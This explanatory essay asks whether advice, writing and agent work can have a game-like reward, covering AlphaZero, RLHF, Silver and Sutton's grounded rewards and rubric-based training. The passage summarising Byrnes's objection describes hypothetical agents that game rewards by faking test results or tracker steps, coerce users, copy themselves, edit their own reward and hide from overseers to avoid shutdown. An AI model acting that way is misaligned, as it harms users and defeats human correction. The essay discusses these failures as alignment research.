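# Whether helpfulness, advice, writing and agent work can have a win condition

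## What a win condition is and why conversation seems to lack one

A win condition is a test, fixed before an activity starts and accepted by the people concerned, that determines which outcome is better. Chess, Go and most other board games have one. In 2017, machine learning programs that trained only on the results of games against themselves reached superhuman play in Go, chess and shogi (Japanese chess). Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, answer questions, give advice, write, and increasingly act as agents, carrying out long tasks on someone's behalf with software, money or customers. Whether that work has a win condition, or could acquire one, affects how far training can improve it and what the training will produce.

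### How a game result trains a player

In reinforcement learning, a system acts and receives a number called the reward, and an algorithm adjusts the system to make actions that earned a high reward more likely. In the simplest version for a board game, the program plays a whole game against a copy of itself (self-play), the rules determine the winner, and the algorithm makes each of the winner's moves slightly more probable and each of the loser's slightly less. A single result is a crude way to judge a hundred or more moves, since winners blunder too. Over very many games, however, blunders occur more often on the losing side, so the errors average out.

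AlphaZero, a program from the AI company DeepMind, refines this with search. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, describe the procedure. A neural network takes a board position and returns two things: p, a probability for each move, and v, a forecast of the final result. Before every move the program uses both to guide 800 simulated continuations, and this search returns a better set of move probabilities, π. When the game ends, the rules give the outcome z, which is −1 for a loss, 0 for a draw and +1 for a win. Training then reduces the quantity

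l = (z − v)² − π·log p + c‖θ‖²

The first term penalises a wrong forecast of the result, the second penalises move probabilities that differ from those of the search, and the third keeps the network's parameters θ small. Only the result, z, comes from outside the program. Training on z makes the forecasts more accurate, better forecasts guide the search toward winning positions, and the network learns to match the search's move probabilities.

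AlphaZero needed only one number per game, the result, to learn chess, shogi and Go, though it took 44 million games of chess, 24 million of shogi and 21 million of Go. In chess, it overtook Stockfish, a conventional champion program, after four hours of training and lost none of their 100 match games. The team trained a separate network for each game, and *Learning to Play* (2026) notes that a network trained for chess cannot play Go well. The algorithm was the same for all three games, and each game had a result.

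### What makes the result usable

Five properties make a game result fit to train on.

1. It is fixed in advance. Players know before the first move how the last position will count. Even Go needed some tidying here. Human scoring rules give no well-defined result when a game stops with the borders of territory unresolved, so Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, trained AlphaZero's predecessor AlphaGo Zero under a stricter variant, the Tromp-Taylor rules, and returned to Chinese rules for its matches.
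2. It is cheap to check. AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games in about three days, or roughly nineteen a second, and a computer scored them all.
3. It is complete. Nothing else matters. A win by half a point earns the same +1 as a rout, and ugly play costs nothing.
4. Everyone concerned accepts it. A loser may regret the result but has no grounds to dispute it.
5. The player cannot alter it. A program can change the position on the board, which is the whole point of playing, but no legal move changes how positions count.

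In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, the AI researcher Jason Wei gives a related list of criteria: everyone agrees on what a good solution is, checking is fast, many checks can run at once, the check closely tracks the quality of the solution, and solutions are easy to rank. He proposes that the ease of training a system on a task is proportional to how well the task meets these criteria. His list covers completeness only by requiring that the check closely track quality, and it omits protection from tampering. That omission matters little for puzzles and competition mathematics, but it matters more once the system being scored has access to the things the score measures.

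The activity must also allow repeated practice. Willison (2025) quotes Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, who says that to practise, a system needs, besides an automatic reward, an environment that is efficient, so that it can make many attempts, and resettable, so that it can start each attempt afresh. Board games easily meet these requirements.

### Substitutes for a result

A conversation has no final position to score, so the developers of language models have built substitutes. The most influential is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People see two answers to the same request and pick the one they prefer. Developers then fit a second network, the reward model, to these choices. It assigns each answer a number r, usually so that the probability of a person preferring answer A to answer B is 1/(1 + exp(r(B) − r(A))). Developers then train the language model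 to produce answers with a high r. Silver and colleagues used the same formula, apart from a scaling constant, to rate AlphaZero against its opponents, but they fitted it to wins and losses rather than to people's opinions.

A verifiable reward does not rely on opinions. A program computes it with a mechanical check, such as running unit tests on code or comparing an answer with the known solution. The reward is easy to compute and fixed in advance, but it may be incomplete. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) points out that developers may also care about an answer's style, consistency or length, and a correctness check does not determine how much each of these should count.

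Human approval is a proxy, a measurable stand-in for the thing wanted. Proxies are subject to Goodhart's law, which in its common form holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. The British economist Charles Goodhart made the original observation about monetary policy in the 1970s. The measure and the thing wanted go together in ordinary cases, but optimisation searches for the highest value of the measure and tends to end in unusual cases where the two diverge. Go does not have this problem, at least when the aim is to win, because the result is not a proxy for anything else.

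### Karpathy's argument of August 2024

Karpathy stated the contrast between games and conversation bluntly in *RLHF is just barely RL*, a post of August 2024. He asked readers to imagine that DeepMind had trained AlphaGo, the program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, on human approval. DeepMind would show people pairs of Go positions, ask which they preferred, collect perhaps 100,000 such comparisons, fit a reward model to them, and train the program to reach positions that the model scored highly. Karpathy called this a "vibe check" and expected it to lead nowhere interesting, for two reasons. People's preferences might be a poor guide to who is winning. Worse, training would soon find bad positions, unlike any in the comparisons, that the reward model happened to score very highly.

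He saw the same fault in language models. A model trained for too long against a reward model may start to answer many requests with a string such as "The the the the the the", which the reward model rates as excellent, though nobody intended it to. Developers can add these answers to the training data, but then similar ones appear. He wrote that in practice they stop training after some hundreds or thousands of steps.

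The Go half of this is a thought experiment. The nearest real experiment is in the AlphaGo Zero paper, whose team also trained a network of the same design to predict human experts' moves. That network started out stronger and remained better at predicting expert moves, but the self-play program was beating it within a day of training. This supports Karpathy's general conclusion that learning from people is a weaker guide than the score. It doesn't test his claim about freak positions, because the network was trained to imitate experts, not to please judges.

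Karpathy asked how one would give an objective reward for tasks outside games, such as summarising an article, answering a slightly ambiguous question about installing software, telling a joke, or rewriting Java code in Python. He thought this was possible in principle but far from trivial. He still saw some use in RLHF, because most people would struggle to write a good poem about paperclips but can pick a good one out of several, and RLHF relies on that easier skill.

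Karpathy also claimed in the post that nobody had yet convincingly shown reinforcement learning with actual rewards on a language model in an open domain and at scale, but this was soon out of date. Willison (2025), in his review of that year, traces the shift to verifiable rewards back to OpenAI's o1, released a month after the post, and Karpathy (2025), in *2025 LLM Year in Review*, called such training the de facto new major stage in building a language model. Training against rubrics, which are lists of weighted criteria for grading an answer, is now common enough to have its own survey, *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026). Of the four examples in the post, code translation now looks the easiest to reward, since one can run both programs on the same inputs and compare the outputs. Jokes are about as hard to reward as they were then. The Decoder's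 *AI researcher Andrej Karpathy says he's "bearish on reinforcement learning"* reports that Karpathy later came to see reward functions in general as unreliable and easy to game, though he still expected their use to grow.

### Three claims that are easy to confuse

To say that a joke or a piece of advice has no objective reward may mean any of three things:

1. No outcome is better or worse than another.
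2. One outcome is better, but nobody can observe which.
3. People can observe the outcomes, but they disagree about which is better.

The strongest claim is that nothing is better or worse, and people most often make it about art. *LLM's Verification Problem* (2026) sets poems and paintings aside on the ground that their evaluation rests largely on social norms or personal sentiment. But that doesn't show that no poem is better than another. If readers' sentiments largely agreed, they would provide a usable test, whatever its philosophical standing, and we can find out whether they agree.

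Sometimes the outcome is hidden. Wei's example is a novel diet, "Eat only bison and broccoli", which takes a moment to propose and years to test on a general population. The diet is either good or bad for people, but finding out takes too long and costs too much for the result to be used in training. Other outcomes can never be observed, because they would have followed from a choice that somebody did not make.

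People can disagree even when they have complete information. An editor and a student may read the same article summary, agree on every fact about it, and want different things from it.

It matters which claim is true because the remedies differ. Better instruments and longer follow-up help when the outcome is hidden. They don't help when it is disputed, because someone then has to decide whose view counts. If no outcome is better than another, training on people's choices would still produce a score, and a system would still learn to raise it, but the score wouldn't measure quality. In Karpathy's example of the ambiguous software question, the outcome is hidden only until someone asks the person what they meant or tries the installation. In his summary example the outcome is disputed, and the joke might fit any of the three claims.

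### Four requests

Four requests will serve as test cases from here on. A person asks a language model whether to leave a job. Another asks for a short story. A third wants help getting fitter. The owner of a small shop asks an AI agent to run it for a month, including ordering stock, setting prices and paying the bills. The table compares each request with the five properties of a game result.

| Request | Fixed in advance | Cheap to check | Complete | Accepted by all | Beyond the system's power to alter |
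|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whether to leave a job | No | No | No | Partly | No |
| A short story | Barely | Yes, if a reader's verdict counts | No | No | Partly |
| Getting fitter | Yes, given a target | Partly | No | Mostly | Partly |
| Running a shop for a month | Yes, given a target | Partly | No | Partly | Only if someone else keeps the accounts |

The advice about the job does worst. The person may not know beforehand whether pay, time with the children or self-respect will matter most, and may find out only by leaving. The consequences take years to appear, nobody can see how life would have gone had the person stayed, and the situation can't be reset. The adviser can also influence the verdict, since a persuasive account of why leaving was brave can change how the person later judges the decision. The person's own judgement surely carries the most authority, though a spouse who depends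 on the salary might not accept it as final.

The difficulty with the story is that the request specifies little beyond length and perhaps genre, and readers may disagree about the result. Practice is easy, since a reader can reach a verdict in ten minutes and a model can write another story at once, as often as anyone likes. But a system trained on readers' verdicts could learn whatever sways them on a quick reading, which may have little to do with what they would value on a second one.

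Fitness goals can be measured. If a person wants to run five kilometres in under thirty minutes by June, a stopwatch can show whether they succeeded, and the model's encouragement can't change the reading. A diary of how fit the person feels would be less reliable. However, the result takes months and depends on whether the person went running at all. It also doesn't show whether the person injured a knee or stopped running after meeting the target.

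The shop looks most like a game, because the owner can name a figure for the end of the month and read it off a bank statement. But if each month counts as one game, a single real shop would have to trade for some 400,000 years to match the 4.9 million games of AlphaGo Zero, so anyone who wants to train on shops needs many of them or a simulation. The figure is also an incomplete measure of how the shop is doing. An agent can raise the month's cash balance in ways that harm the shop, such as leaving suppliers unpaid, letting the shelves run empty or selling customers things they will return the next month. An agent that keeps the books can also improve the figure without changing anything in the business. The owner might accept the figure anyway, but suppliers and staff had no part in choosing it.

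Fitness and the shop at least produce numbers without a judge. David Silver, who worked on both AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero, and Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, propose to build on measured consequences of this kind.

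## The view that the world supplies the score

In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, a book chapter released in April 2025, Silver and Sutton argue that AI systems are running out of things to learn from people. Language models owe their breadth to human text and ratings. Silver and Sutton believe that this source is close to its limit in mathematics, coding and science, and that it could never have contained theorems or technologies nobody has discovered. They want agents to learn mainly from the results of their own actions.

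Silver and Sutton's leading example is AlphaProof, a DeepMind program that writes mathematical proofs in a formal language that a computer can check. It began with about a hundred thousand proofs by human mathematicians, generated a hundred million more by trial and error against the checker, and became the first program to reach medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. But a proof checker has nearly all the properties of a game result, so AlphaProof shows only that the method carries over to another field with a firm score. Silver and Sutton want to extend the method to health, education and everyday assistance, where no checker exists, so their case depends on what they would use instead.

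### Judging an answer and measuring what it caused

They call the usual practice human prejudgement. An expert rates the system's proposal, or picks the best of several, before anyone has acted on it. A grounded reward instead comes from the environment as a result of the action. A health assistant's reward could depend on the user's resting heart rate, sleep and activity levels, and a language tutor's on the pupil's exam results. The reward could depend on measured carbon dioxide levels for an agent that aims to slow global warming, and on a material's strength or stiffness for an agent that designs materials.

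They argue that prejudgement usually limits what a system can achieve. Suppose a coaching model proposes an unusual training programme that would lower people's heart rates more than the standard one. Raters who know the standard programme mark the unusual one down, training makes the model less likely to propose it, and it disappears before anyone has tried it. If the reward comes from heart rates instead, the programme scores well once people follow it, so the system can learn things its raters don't know.

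Silver and Sutton call this ceiling "impenetrable", which seems too strong. Karpathy's example of a poem about paperclips illustrates how training on ratings can take a system past what its raters could write. The system can improve only as far as raters can recognise better work by reading it. Careful reading is enough to judge a proof but not a fitness programme, because two programmes can look equally sensible and have quite different effects.

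A grounded reward can still come from a person. The user of a cooking assistant can report whether the cake was tasty, and other users can report how tired they felt after exercise or how bad a headache was. The chapter counts these reports as grounded because each measures a consequence after the person has lived through it, whereas an expert who reads the recipe and predicts a good cake is prejudging it. A footnote makes the same point about a dog, which learns entirely from experience even though people are part of that experience.

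When the request is for a short story and the person wants to be entertained, reading the story is the outcome, so a verdict after reading already counts as grounded. For stories and jokes, RLHF therefore comes close to what Silver and Sutton recommend, except that hired strangers give the verdict instead of the person who asked. A rater who compares two answers to the question about leaving a job is plainly prejudging them. A grounded reward would need the person's own report some years later, and by then it might be impossible to trace the result to the advice.

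Grounding also doesn't guarantee that a signal is the right one. An exam result measures an effect of teaching, but an exam board wrote the questions, and a pupil can pass Spanish without being able to hold a conversation in it. The chapter lists "likes" among the signals that the world offers, along with profit, sales, income, energy consumption, pleasure and pain. An agent that learned from likes would have a grounded reward, but that reward would encourage it to flatter people.

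### One reward or many

Silver and Sutton mention an argument that a single signal of this kind may be sufficient to produce broad intelligence if an agent pursues it well enough. They proposed this hypothesis in the 2021 paper *Reward is Enough*, written with Satinder Singh and Doina Precup. AI researchers have traditionally given each ability its own goal, such as recognising objects for perception. The hypothesis is that perception, memory, planning and communication could all emerge from pursuing one reward, because even a simple goal requires many skills in a complex environment. An agent that ran a shop and was rewarded only for profit would have to forecast demand, bargain with suppliers and write to customers. University lecture slides on the paper include a suggestion that "Interaction + Goals are enough" would be a better name.

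The hypothesis is about ability, so it may be correct without helping us find a win condition for advice. If almost any rich signal would produce a capable agent, an agent's capability is no evidence that its developers chose the right signal. The shop agent might become an excellent conversationalist and use that skill to sell people things they don't need. Silver and Sutton accept that a single signal doesn't appear to suit a general-purpose assistant, which has to pursue whatever its user asks for.

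They also acknowledge that reinforcement learning, which mastered backgammon, Go, poker, StarCraft II and the cooling of data centres, did not cross from closed problems with one precise reward to open-ended problems with "a plurality of seemingly ill-defined rewards". Developers turned to human data because it covered a huge variety of tasks, but according to the chapter, this meant giving up the ability of a system like AlphaZero to discover things for itself. Much of the argument depends on the word "seemingly". If rewards for everyday tasks only look ill-defined because nobody has yet connected them to measurements, better connections will solve the problem.

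### The two-level scheme

The chapter sketches one way to make those connections:

1. The user states a broad goal in words, such as "improve my fitness" or "help me learn Spanish".
2. A neural network takes in the agent's dealings with both the user and the environment, and returns a single number as the reward. It selects and combines signals to suit the goal: heart rate, sleep and steps for fitness, or exam results for Spanish.
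3. The agent learns by trial and error to increase that number, without further human input.
4. From time to time the user reports how satisfied they are, and this feedback adjusts the network, which may then choose other signals or combine them differently.

The scheme is easier to examine in symbols. Let x stand for the measured signals, and let R(x; w) be the reward, where w stands for the network's adjustable parameters. The agent searches for the behaviour π that earns the most reward under the current parameters, and the outer process searches for the parameters whose resulting behaviour pleases the user most:

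π(w) = the behaviour that maximises the expected value of R(x; w)

w* = the parameters that maximise F(π(w))

Here F is the user's feedback. Silver and Sutton expect a small amount of human data to support a large amount of learning because the agent uses R constantly, while the outer process uses F only occasionally. They add in a footnote that one may regard the user's grounded feedback as the overall objective and R as a means of reaching it. On that reading, the score comes from the user, with the sensors supplying evidence.

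The scheme's reward is also no longer fixed in advance, which was part of what made game results so useful. Silver and Sutton chose this deliberately because they expect the first choice of reward to be wrong quite often and want someone to be able to correct it.

### Two coaching plans

A numerical example shows how much the choice of reward matters. Suppose a user asks to get fitter, and the reward combines the three signals in the chapter's example. Over three months, a running plan would lower the user's resting heart rate by 8 beats a minute and add 4,000 steps a day, but the early starts would cut sleep by half an hour a night. A walking plan would lower the heart rate by 4 beats and add 2,000 steps and half an hour of sleep.

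To add these up, the reward function needs a common scale, such as one point for 4 beats, 2,000 steps or 30 minutes of sleep. It also needs weights that add up to 1. One set could favour the heart (0.5 for heart rate, 0.3 for steps, 0.2 for sleep) and another could favour sleep (0.3, 0.2 and 0.5).

| Plan | Heart rate | Steps | Sleep | Score, weights favouring the heart | Score, weights favouring sleep |
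|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running | 2 | 2 | −1 | 1.4 | 0.5 |
| Walking | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

Running wins with the first weights and walking with the second. A cardiologist might reasonably choose the first set and the parent of a small baby the second, and the user who typed "improve my fitness" didn't specify any weights. Walking scores 1 whatever the weights, and running scores 2 − 3s, where s is the weight on sleep, so running wins whenever s is below one third.

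The choice of units determines the result just as the weights do, but less visibly, so equal weights are not neutral. They produce a tie here only because a point of sleep is half an hour. If a point were a full hour, running would score 1.17 and walking 0.83.

The choice of weights matters more in training, because an agent can go beyond two ready-made plans. With the weights that favour the heart, it raises its score whenever it trades half an hour of the user's sleep for more than about 1,330 extra steps, and the rate is the same for the fifth half-hour as for the first. A neural network could learn a more sensible curve, in which sleep becomes more valuable as it runs short, but it would have to learn that curve from someone.

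The developers decide which signals the network can use and what it does before it has any feedback. The user has the best claim to decide the rest, but few people know how much they value steps relative to sleep, so the scheme infers this from their satisfaction. That takes more feedback than the chapter suggests. Even a user who had tried both plans and preferred walking would show only that s is above one third. Three weights that add up to 1 leave two unknowns, and a hundred leave ninety-nine. Each honest report on a fitness plan takes weeks to arrive. A company could learn much faster by pooling reports from thousands of users, but it would then have the weights of an average user, who may not resemble the one asking.

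### Byrnes's objection

Steven Byrnes, who researches how to give reinforcement learning agents safe motivations, wrote a quick and hostile reply to the chapter, *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2025). He agrees that the most powerful future systems will probably learn in roughly this way, but he denies that the two-level scheme would make them do what people want. He expects two kinds of failure.

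Specification gaming occurs when unwanted behaviour earns a high reward. In the boat-racing game Coast Runners, an agent collected points by driving its boat in circles instead of finishing the course. A coding agent can earn full marks by replacing the tests with a line that always reports success.

Goal misgeneralisation arises inside the agent. An agent that plans ahead has to judge each plan before carrying it out, so it relies on a learned estimate of the reward, called the value function, which may be wrong in unfamiliar situations. When the agent carries out a bad plan, the real reward normally corrects the estimate afterwards. But if the plan was to copy itself to another computer or edit its own reward function, the correction comes too late. Byrnes compares this to people refusing an addictive drug that their brain's reward system would score highly, because their learned values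 rank it low. The refusal is wise from the person's point of view, but a programmer who wrote the reward would see an agent that no longer pursues it.

He then goes through the chapter's examples. An agent that earns reward from heart rate, sleep and steps could raise that reward by threatening to kill the user unless they do endless cardio, or by drugging them to sleep. If a wearable tracker counts the steps, the agent could attach the tracker to a paint shaker. An agent with five years to teach someone Spanish could make copies of itself to earn or steal money for tutors, or it could bribe the examiner. Adding the user's feedback to the reward gives the agent a reason to force the user to give good feedback.

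Byrnes finds the description of the two-level scheme vague and says he may have misread it. He pictures two buttons on a wall, marked "good" and "bad". Pressing them trains a small system that chooses weights for, say, a hundred signals. He calls the space of possible settings "a 100-dimensional snake pit". If every setting leads a powerful agent to dangerous behaviour, a clever method for choosing among them doesn't help.

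He argues that reinforcement learning works as well as it does because developers watch what the agent does, switch it off when it misbehaves, change the reward and try again. He expects this loop to keep working for quite a while and to produce impressive and profitable systems. It stops working once an agent plans well enough to treat the programmers' intervention as another obstacle to get around, for example by hiding what it is doing until nobody can switch it off.

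### Does the scheme survive it?

Silver and Sutton anticipate part of this. People who set goals for one another also notice when someone games the target or neglects long-term well-being, and they change the goal. A reward function that responds to signs of human concern could change in the same way, well before paperclip production consumes the Earth's resources (the stock example of a badly chosen goal). They concede that, as with human goals, "there is no guarantee of perfect alignment". Silver went a little further on a DeepMind podcast that Byrnes quotes. He said such a system might be safer than earlier ones that pursue fixed goals, though he did not claim to have a finished answer.

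There is a better argument for their view. The snake-pit argument assumes that every setting of the reward is bad, but whether that is true depends on how much power the agent has. A coach that can only send messages cannot lock anyone in a gym, so some weightings are clearly better than others for such an agent, and tuning them is worthwhile. The assumption also fits a plain sum of sensor readings better than it fits the chapter's network, which takes in the conversation with the user as well. In *Foom & Doom 2*, a later essay, Byrnes traces failures of this kind to reward functions being written in code instead of natural language. A network that could interpret ordinary language might learn that "improve my fitness" doesn't include kidnapping.

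The fitness example allows a rough test of both sides:

- Suppose the agent starts with the weights that favour the heart and recommends running at dawn. The user is exhausted within two weeks and complains, the weight on sleep rises above one third, and the agent switches to walking. Tuning has done what its designers hoped.
- Now suppose that the tracker counts arm movements as steps, and the agent finds that users who wear it while cooking and cleaning record thousands more. It recommends housework, the numbers rise, and the user is delighted. Satisfaction goes up, so the feedback strengthens the fault. No one has been coerced, and the agent needs no more power than a phone app has.
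- Finally, suppose that the agent controls the user's door locks, money and medical prescriptions. The user may notice the fault and hate it and still be unable to do anything about it.

So user feedback repairs faults that the user can notice and is still free to reject. That covers much of ordinary assistance, and Byrnes doesn't deny it, since his own debugging loop relies on the same kind of correction. But it doesn't cover the mild tracker case, which seems to me a harder problem for the scheme than the death threats, because it could happen with present technology.

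Like the reward model in RLHF, the network that computes the reward is fitted to human feedback, so Karpathy's worry about freak positions applies here too. Byrnes similarly notes in a footnote that a learning algorithm inside the reward function changes the form of gaming but doesn't remove it. Still, sensor readings are harder to fake than a persuasive paragraph.

Neither side has experimental evidence about the larger danger. The chapter describes the two-level scheme without testing it, and Byrnes is forecasting the behaviour of agents that nobody has built. His forecast bears directly on the proposal because Silver and Sutton want agents that act on their own for months or years, which they acknowledge leaves people fewer opportunities to step in. Byrnes grants that shorter tasks would reduce the danger, but they would also remove the long-term planning that makes the proposal attractive.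 Commercial success in the next few years would be little evidence against his forecast, because he predicts that too.

### Two companies and the return of the simulator

Both men have since founded companies. Silver left DeepMind to start Ineffable Intelligence in London. According to The Decoder's *Google Deepmind pioneer David Silver departs to found AI startup*, he aims to build a superintelligence that never stops learning and discovers the foundations of knowledge for itself. Kahn (2026), in *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders," hiring veterans from Google DeepMind*, reports that the company raised $1.1 billion in April 2026 at a valuation of $5 billion, and calls this the largest seed investment ever made in Europe. Three of the six new hires worked with Silver on AlphaStar, DeepMind's StarCraft II program. Stanciuc (2026), in *AlphaGo’s David Silver puts his superintelligence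 bet on Google Cloud*, reported that the company chose Google Cloud in June to supply its computing.

*Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence*, published by the company's investor Sequoia Capital, describes a method that uses no pre-training or human data, only agents that learn from an environment. This is stricter than the chapter's approach, whose main example, AlphaProof, started from human proofs. The company plans to train in simulations, which it has not described. It has little choice, since an agent that starts from nothing makes an enormous number of mistakes, and no one would let it make them on patients or customers. The chapter says that real-world experience arrives slowly and that this may limit how fast AI can improve itself.

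Sutton instead founded Oak Lab with his former student Khurram Javed to build agents that keep learning from their own experience. In the Sequoia Capital podcast episode *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, the two call synthetic data "a big mistake". They argue that the world is vastly more complex than any agent or simulator, so an agent must keep correcting its approximations. This argument counts against relying on either synthetic data or simulation, though they aren't quite the same.

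Simulation brings back the question of who decides the score. In Go, the rules existed long before the program, and players already accepted them. In a simulated shop, a programmer decides how customers respond to a price rise and whether a supplier stops delivering after two unpaid invoices. If the programmer forgets to make suppliers react to unpaid invoices, the agent learns that paying them is a waste of money. Its reward still comes from the consequences of its actions, but a person invented those consequences beforehand, much as an expert who judges a recipe before anyone bakes it imagines how the cake will taste.

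Some simulators avoid this problem. Silver and Sutton reasonably count measurements from a materials simulator as grounded, because engineers can make the material and check whether the predicted strength was right. Ineffable could make a lot of progress in mathematics, physics and engineering with such simulators. Conversation and advice are harder, because the simulator would have to contain people who react plausibly to what the agent tells them and have opinions about how things turned out. Developers would have to base those people on human data, which the company intends to do without, or on their own assumptions about what people want.

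## The view that a good enough score can be built

A simulator of conversation would contain its programmers' guesses about what people want. Other researchers write such guesses down as a list of criteria, which anyone can read, dispute and change. They claim that people can construct a score for a poem or a piece of advice that is accurate enough to train on, even if neither has a natural one. The score could come from listing what a good answer contains, or from having models compete and judging which did better.

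### How criteria become a number

Teachers have long marked essays with rubrics. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026) surveys the use of rubrics with language models and sorts them by how finely they divide up quality. The finest-grained rubrics consist of yes-or-no questions, such as whether an answer mentions a particular risk. These leave a grader less room for personal taste than a request to rate the whole answer out of ten.

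Suppose a rubric has k criteria. Let w₁ to w_k be their weights, and let c_j be 1 if the answer meets criterion j and 0 if it doesn't. The reward is the sum of the weights met divided by the sum of all the weights:

r = (w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … + w_k c_k) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + w_k)

A judge model sets each c after reading the request, the answer and the criterion. Dividing by the total keeps every reward between 0 and 1, so a question with twenty criteria doesn't count for more than a question with seven.

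Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) used this formula in *Rubrics as Rewards* to train a model in medicine and science. They point out that a verifiable reward is the special case with one criterion, "the answer matches the known solution", and a weight of 1. On this view, checking a sum and grading medical advice are the same kind of operation, except that advice needs more criteria.

They require a rubric to reflect expert knowledge, cover several aspects of quality including common mistakes, weight the criteria by importance, and consist of items that a grader can check one at a time without expertise. In one of their examples, a 65-kilogram patient's blood has become dangerously acidic. The textbook formula gives 780 units of sodium bicarbonate, but doctors normally correct only part of the deficit at first. The rubric requires the answer to recommend about 150 units over the first four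 hours and gives somewhat less weight to an explanation of why a rapid full correction is risky. A grader that knows no medicine can check for both. Expertise is needed only to write the rubric, which is done once per question.

### A rubric for the job question

The same procedure can be applied mechanically to the question of whether to leave a job. Gunjal and colleagues sort criteria into four categories with fixed weights: essential (1.0), important (0.7), optional (0.3) and pitfall (0.9). They phrase pitfalls positively, so an answer earns the weight by avoiding the mistake. The rubric below is invented but uses their weights.

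| Criterion | Weight | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asks about savings, dependants and other offers | 1.0 | Yes | No |
| Covers the costs of staying as well as of leaving | 1.0 | Yes | Yes |
| Suggests a step the person can undo, such as applying elsewhere before resigning | 0.7 | Yes | Yes |
| Considers others who rely on the salary | 0.7 | Yes | Yes |
| Acknowledges how the person feels | 0.3 | No | Yes |
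| Avoids telling the person what to do | 0.9 | Yes | No |

Answer A is careful and a little cold. It scores 4.3 out of 4.6, or 0.93. Answer B is warm and recommends leaving as soon as another offer arrives. It scores 2.7 out of 4.6, or 0.59.

Now suppose the rubric's author thinks people who ask for advice should get it. The author replaces the last criterion with "gives a clear recommendation" and marks it essential. The total becomes 4.7, and B wins by 0.79 to 0.72. Both versions of the rubric are defensible. A counsellor might write the first and an old friend the second, and a person who has agonised over the decision for three years may need a clear recommendation.

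The weights matter much less in this example than they did for the coaching plans in the previous section, because there an agent could keep trading sleep for steps. If every criterion counted equally, A would still win under the first rubric, by five criteria to four, and B would win under the second by the same margin. A yes-or-no criterion counts only once, so an answer that mentions the family's finances five times scores no higher than one that mentions them once. But the criterion also gives no extra credit for discussing them well.

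### What the first experiment found

Gunjal and colleagues, most of whom work at the data company Scale AI, needed far more rubrics than experts could write, so they had OpenAI models write them for about 20,000 medical and 20,000 science questions. They gave the models a reference answer to each question in place of an expert's guidance.

The team then trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). For each question the model wrote sixteen answers, and GPT-4o-mini graded them against the rubric. GRPO made the answers that scored above the group's average more likely and the rest less likely. For comparison, the team trained the same model with a judge that had no rubric and rated each answer from 1 to 10.

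Rubrics produced relative gains over the plain ratings of up to 31% on HealthBench, a set of 5,000 clinical conversations with criteria written by physicians, and up to 7% on GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test. The GPQA-Diamond gain is better evidence because each question has a right answer. GPT-4o-mini graded both the training answers and the HealthBench answers, so a model that had only learned what GPT-4o-mini favors would also have improved on HealthBench.

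A smaller experiment, with 1,000 HealthBench conversations held back for testing, shows where the gains came from:

| What the judge had during training | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| The answer only | 23.9% |
| The answer and a reference answer | 31.7% |
| A rubric that a model wrote without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| A rubric that physicians wrote | 34.8% |
| A rubric that a model wrote from a reference answer | 35.9% |

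Rubrics written by a model did as well as rubrics written by doctors, which makes the method easier to apply widely. But the reference answer alone accounted for about two thirds of the total gain. Nobody has a reference answer to the question about leaving a job, so the nearest comparison is the rubric that a model wrote without one.

Two other results count against the formula itself. The best version gave the judge the whole list and asked for one overall rating instead of adding up weights, because fixed weighted sums proved brittle. When the team removed the category labels, the score was 38.8%, slightly above the 37.2% with the full rubrics. Like the job example, this suggests that choosing the criteria matters more than weighting them. Using one fixed list of generic criteria for every question, such as "the response is concise", did worse than writing rubrics for each question.

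### Choosing criteria after reading the answers

A rubric that someone writes in advance may miss the difference between two particular answers. Jia, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Open Rubric System*, therefore have the judge write its criteria after it has read both. Their team, most of which works on Alibaba's Qwen models, gives the judge a general guide called a meta-rubric, which sets out what criteria to write, which to prioritise and which faults are never acceptable. The judge then:

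1. lists the important differences between the two answers;
2. writes weighted criteria that bear on those differences;
3. compares the answers on each criterion, with a verdict v from −2 (the first answer is much worse) to 2 (much better).

A calculation outside the judge takes the weighted average of the verdicts, s = Σwv / Σw. For the two answers about the job, the judge might write two criteria, responding to what the person asked (weight 0.6) and taking account of their circumstances (weight 0.4). If A is slightly worse on the first (−1) and much better on the second (2), then s = −0.6 + 0.8 = 0.2, a narrow win for A. During training, the system compares each new answer with one answer drawn at random from the same group. It also adds or subtracts points for anything a program can check, such as a word limit.

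The meta-rubric is fixed before the answers exist, but the criteria no longer are. Jia and colleagues improve the meta-rubric by trial and error. A second model proposes additions, deletions and changes, and the judge uses each version to pick the better answer in about 2,000 pairs that people have already compared. The team keeps the versions that lead the judge to agree with people most often. As in RLHF, the method ultimately relies on human comparisons, but it uses them to revise a text that anyone can read and edit instead of an opaque reward model, and the judge itself needs no training.

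On four benchmarks that measure agreement with known preferences, the system averaged 89.4, against 84.3 for the best open reward model. The edited meta-rubric accounted for some of this lead. With the original expert-written meta-rubric, the score on one benchmark fell from 90.7 to 85.4.

The gains were smaller when the team trained a model on the resulting scores. That model averaged 71.3 over five public tests, compared with 68.4 for one trained with an ordinary reward model. Nearly three quarters of the improvement came from JudgeMark, a test of how well a model judges writing. The score on EQ-Bench, which tests emotional understanding and is the closest of the five to personal advice, fell from 82.2 to 81.2. Better scoring didn't improve the model's results on this test, though one point is a small difference.

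### Researching the criteria first

Mei, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Research as Rubric for Reinforcement Learning*, think rubrics go wrong earlier, when a model writes them from memory and falls back on generic virtues such as clarity. In their system, a model searches for evidence about the question in several rounds, each building on the last. It collects facts, requirements and common mistakes, and turns them into yes-or-no criteria. The reward is the share of these criteria that the answer meets.

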